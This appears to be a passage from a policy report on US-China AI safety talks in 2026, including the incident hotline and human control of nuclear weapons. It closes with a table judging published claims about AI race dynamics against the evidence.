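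The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, their negotiators held a first discussion of AI as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

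ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it in November. The American announcement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording, but it kept its own. The difference in terms could matter if the two sides ever have to decide which systems an agreement covers.

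Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Its aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the promised November exchange.

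The incident channel will need a lot of preparation to be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. One example would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

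A hotline does little to solve the trust dilemma, because governments can use it to warn each other after an accident but not to check how careful the other side is being beforehand. Shared methods for testing models might help more, if each side could see the other using them.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreements might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

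Several nuclear powers have also promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, which goes against the forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues that armed forces would gradually hand such decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control, since a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind during the Cold War.

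### Verdicts on the claims

The table shows a verdict on each main claim as of late November 2026. "Undecided" means that the claim's condition has not been met or that the evidence is missing or mixed.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will weaken precautions because rivals do or might | Borne out for written commitments, undecided for safeguards in use | OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors, but OpenAI later tightened its controls |
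| A race could leave no time for adequate precautions (OpenAI's Charter) | Undecided | OpenAI found time to pause, but mostly after incidents |
| Companies can compete to be safer (Anthropic) | Borne out in part | Safety frameworks spread, but Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause |
| Regulation will fail because jurisdictions compete (the view Shulman described in 2009) | Undecided | Washington removed rules and cited China, while California, New York and the EU added some |
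| More hostility or more teams mean more danger (Armstrong and colleagues) | Undecided | Nobody has measured hostility, and there is only one race to observe |
| Competing teams can't share what they learn about control (Bostrom) | Contradicted as an absolute claim | OpenAI published a technical report on its own failure |
| Talk of a race is harmful in itself (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Undecided, with some support | Companies used it against regulation, but might have prevailed without it |
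| Countries that believe in a race will rush unsafe systems into use (Scharre) | Undecided | The US wants to buy military AI faster, but this doesn't show that it tests less |
| Armed forces will let AI decide when to retaliate (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | Several states have promised the opposite, but outsiders can't easily check |
| China was racing towards AGI (Helberg) | Contradicted by the public evidence | Its national plans emphasise everyday uses of AI |
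| With a two-month lead, the US would race without restraint (Aschenbrenner) | Undecided | No US government has yet faced that choice during an intelligence explosion |
| The US will have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Undecided | None of the programmes so far fits, but the deadline has not passed |
| Governments that see AI as a matter of national survival will give up on restraint (Futerman) | Undecided | The US and China began talks, but neither has accepted a binding limit |
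| A merger of American developers would make a pause harder (Hadshar and Davidson) | Undecided | The developers remain separate |
| Amodei's 2024 strategy would make both sides cut corners (Tegmark) | Undecided | The US restricted chips but did not build the coalition he proposed |
| A race to superintelligence would move resources away from control research (Katzke and Futerman) | Undecided | No public accounts show how the US and China divide those resources |
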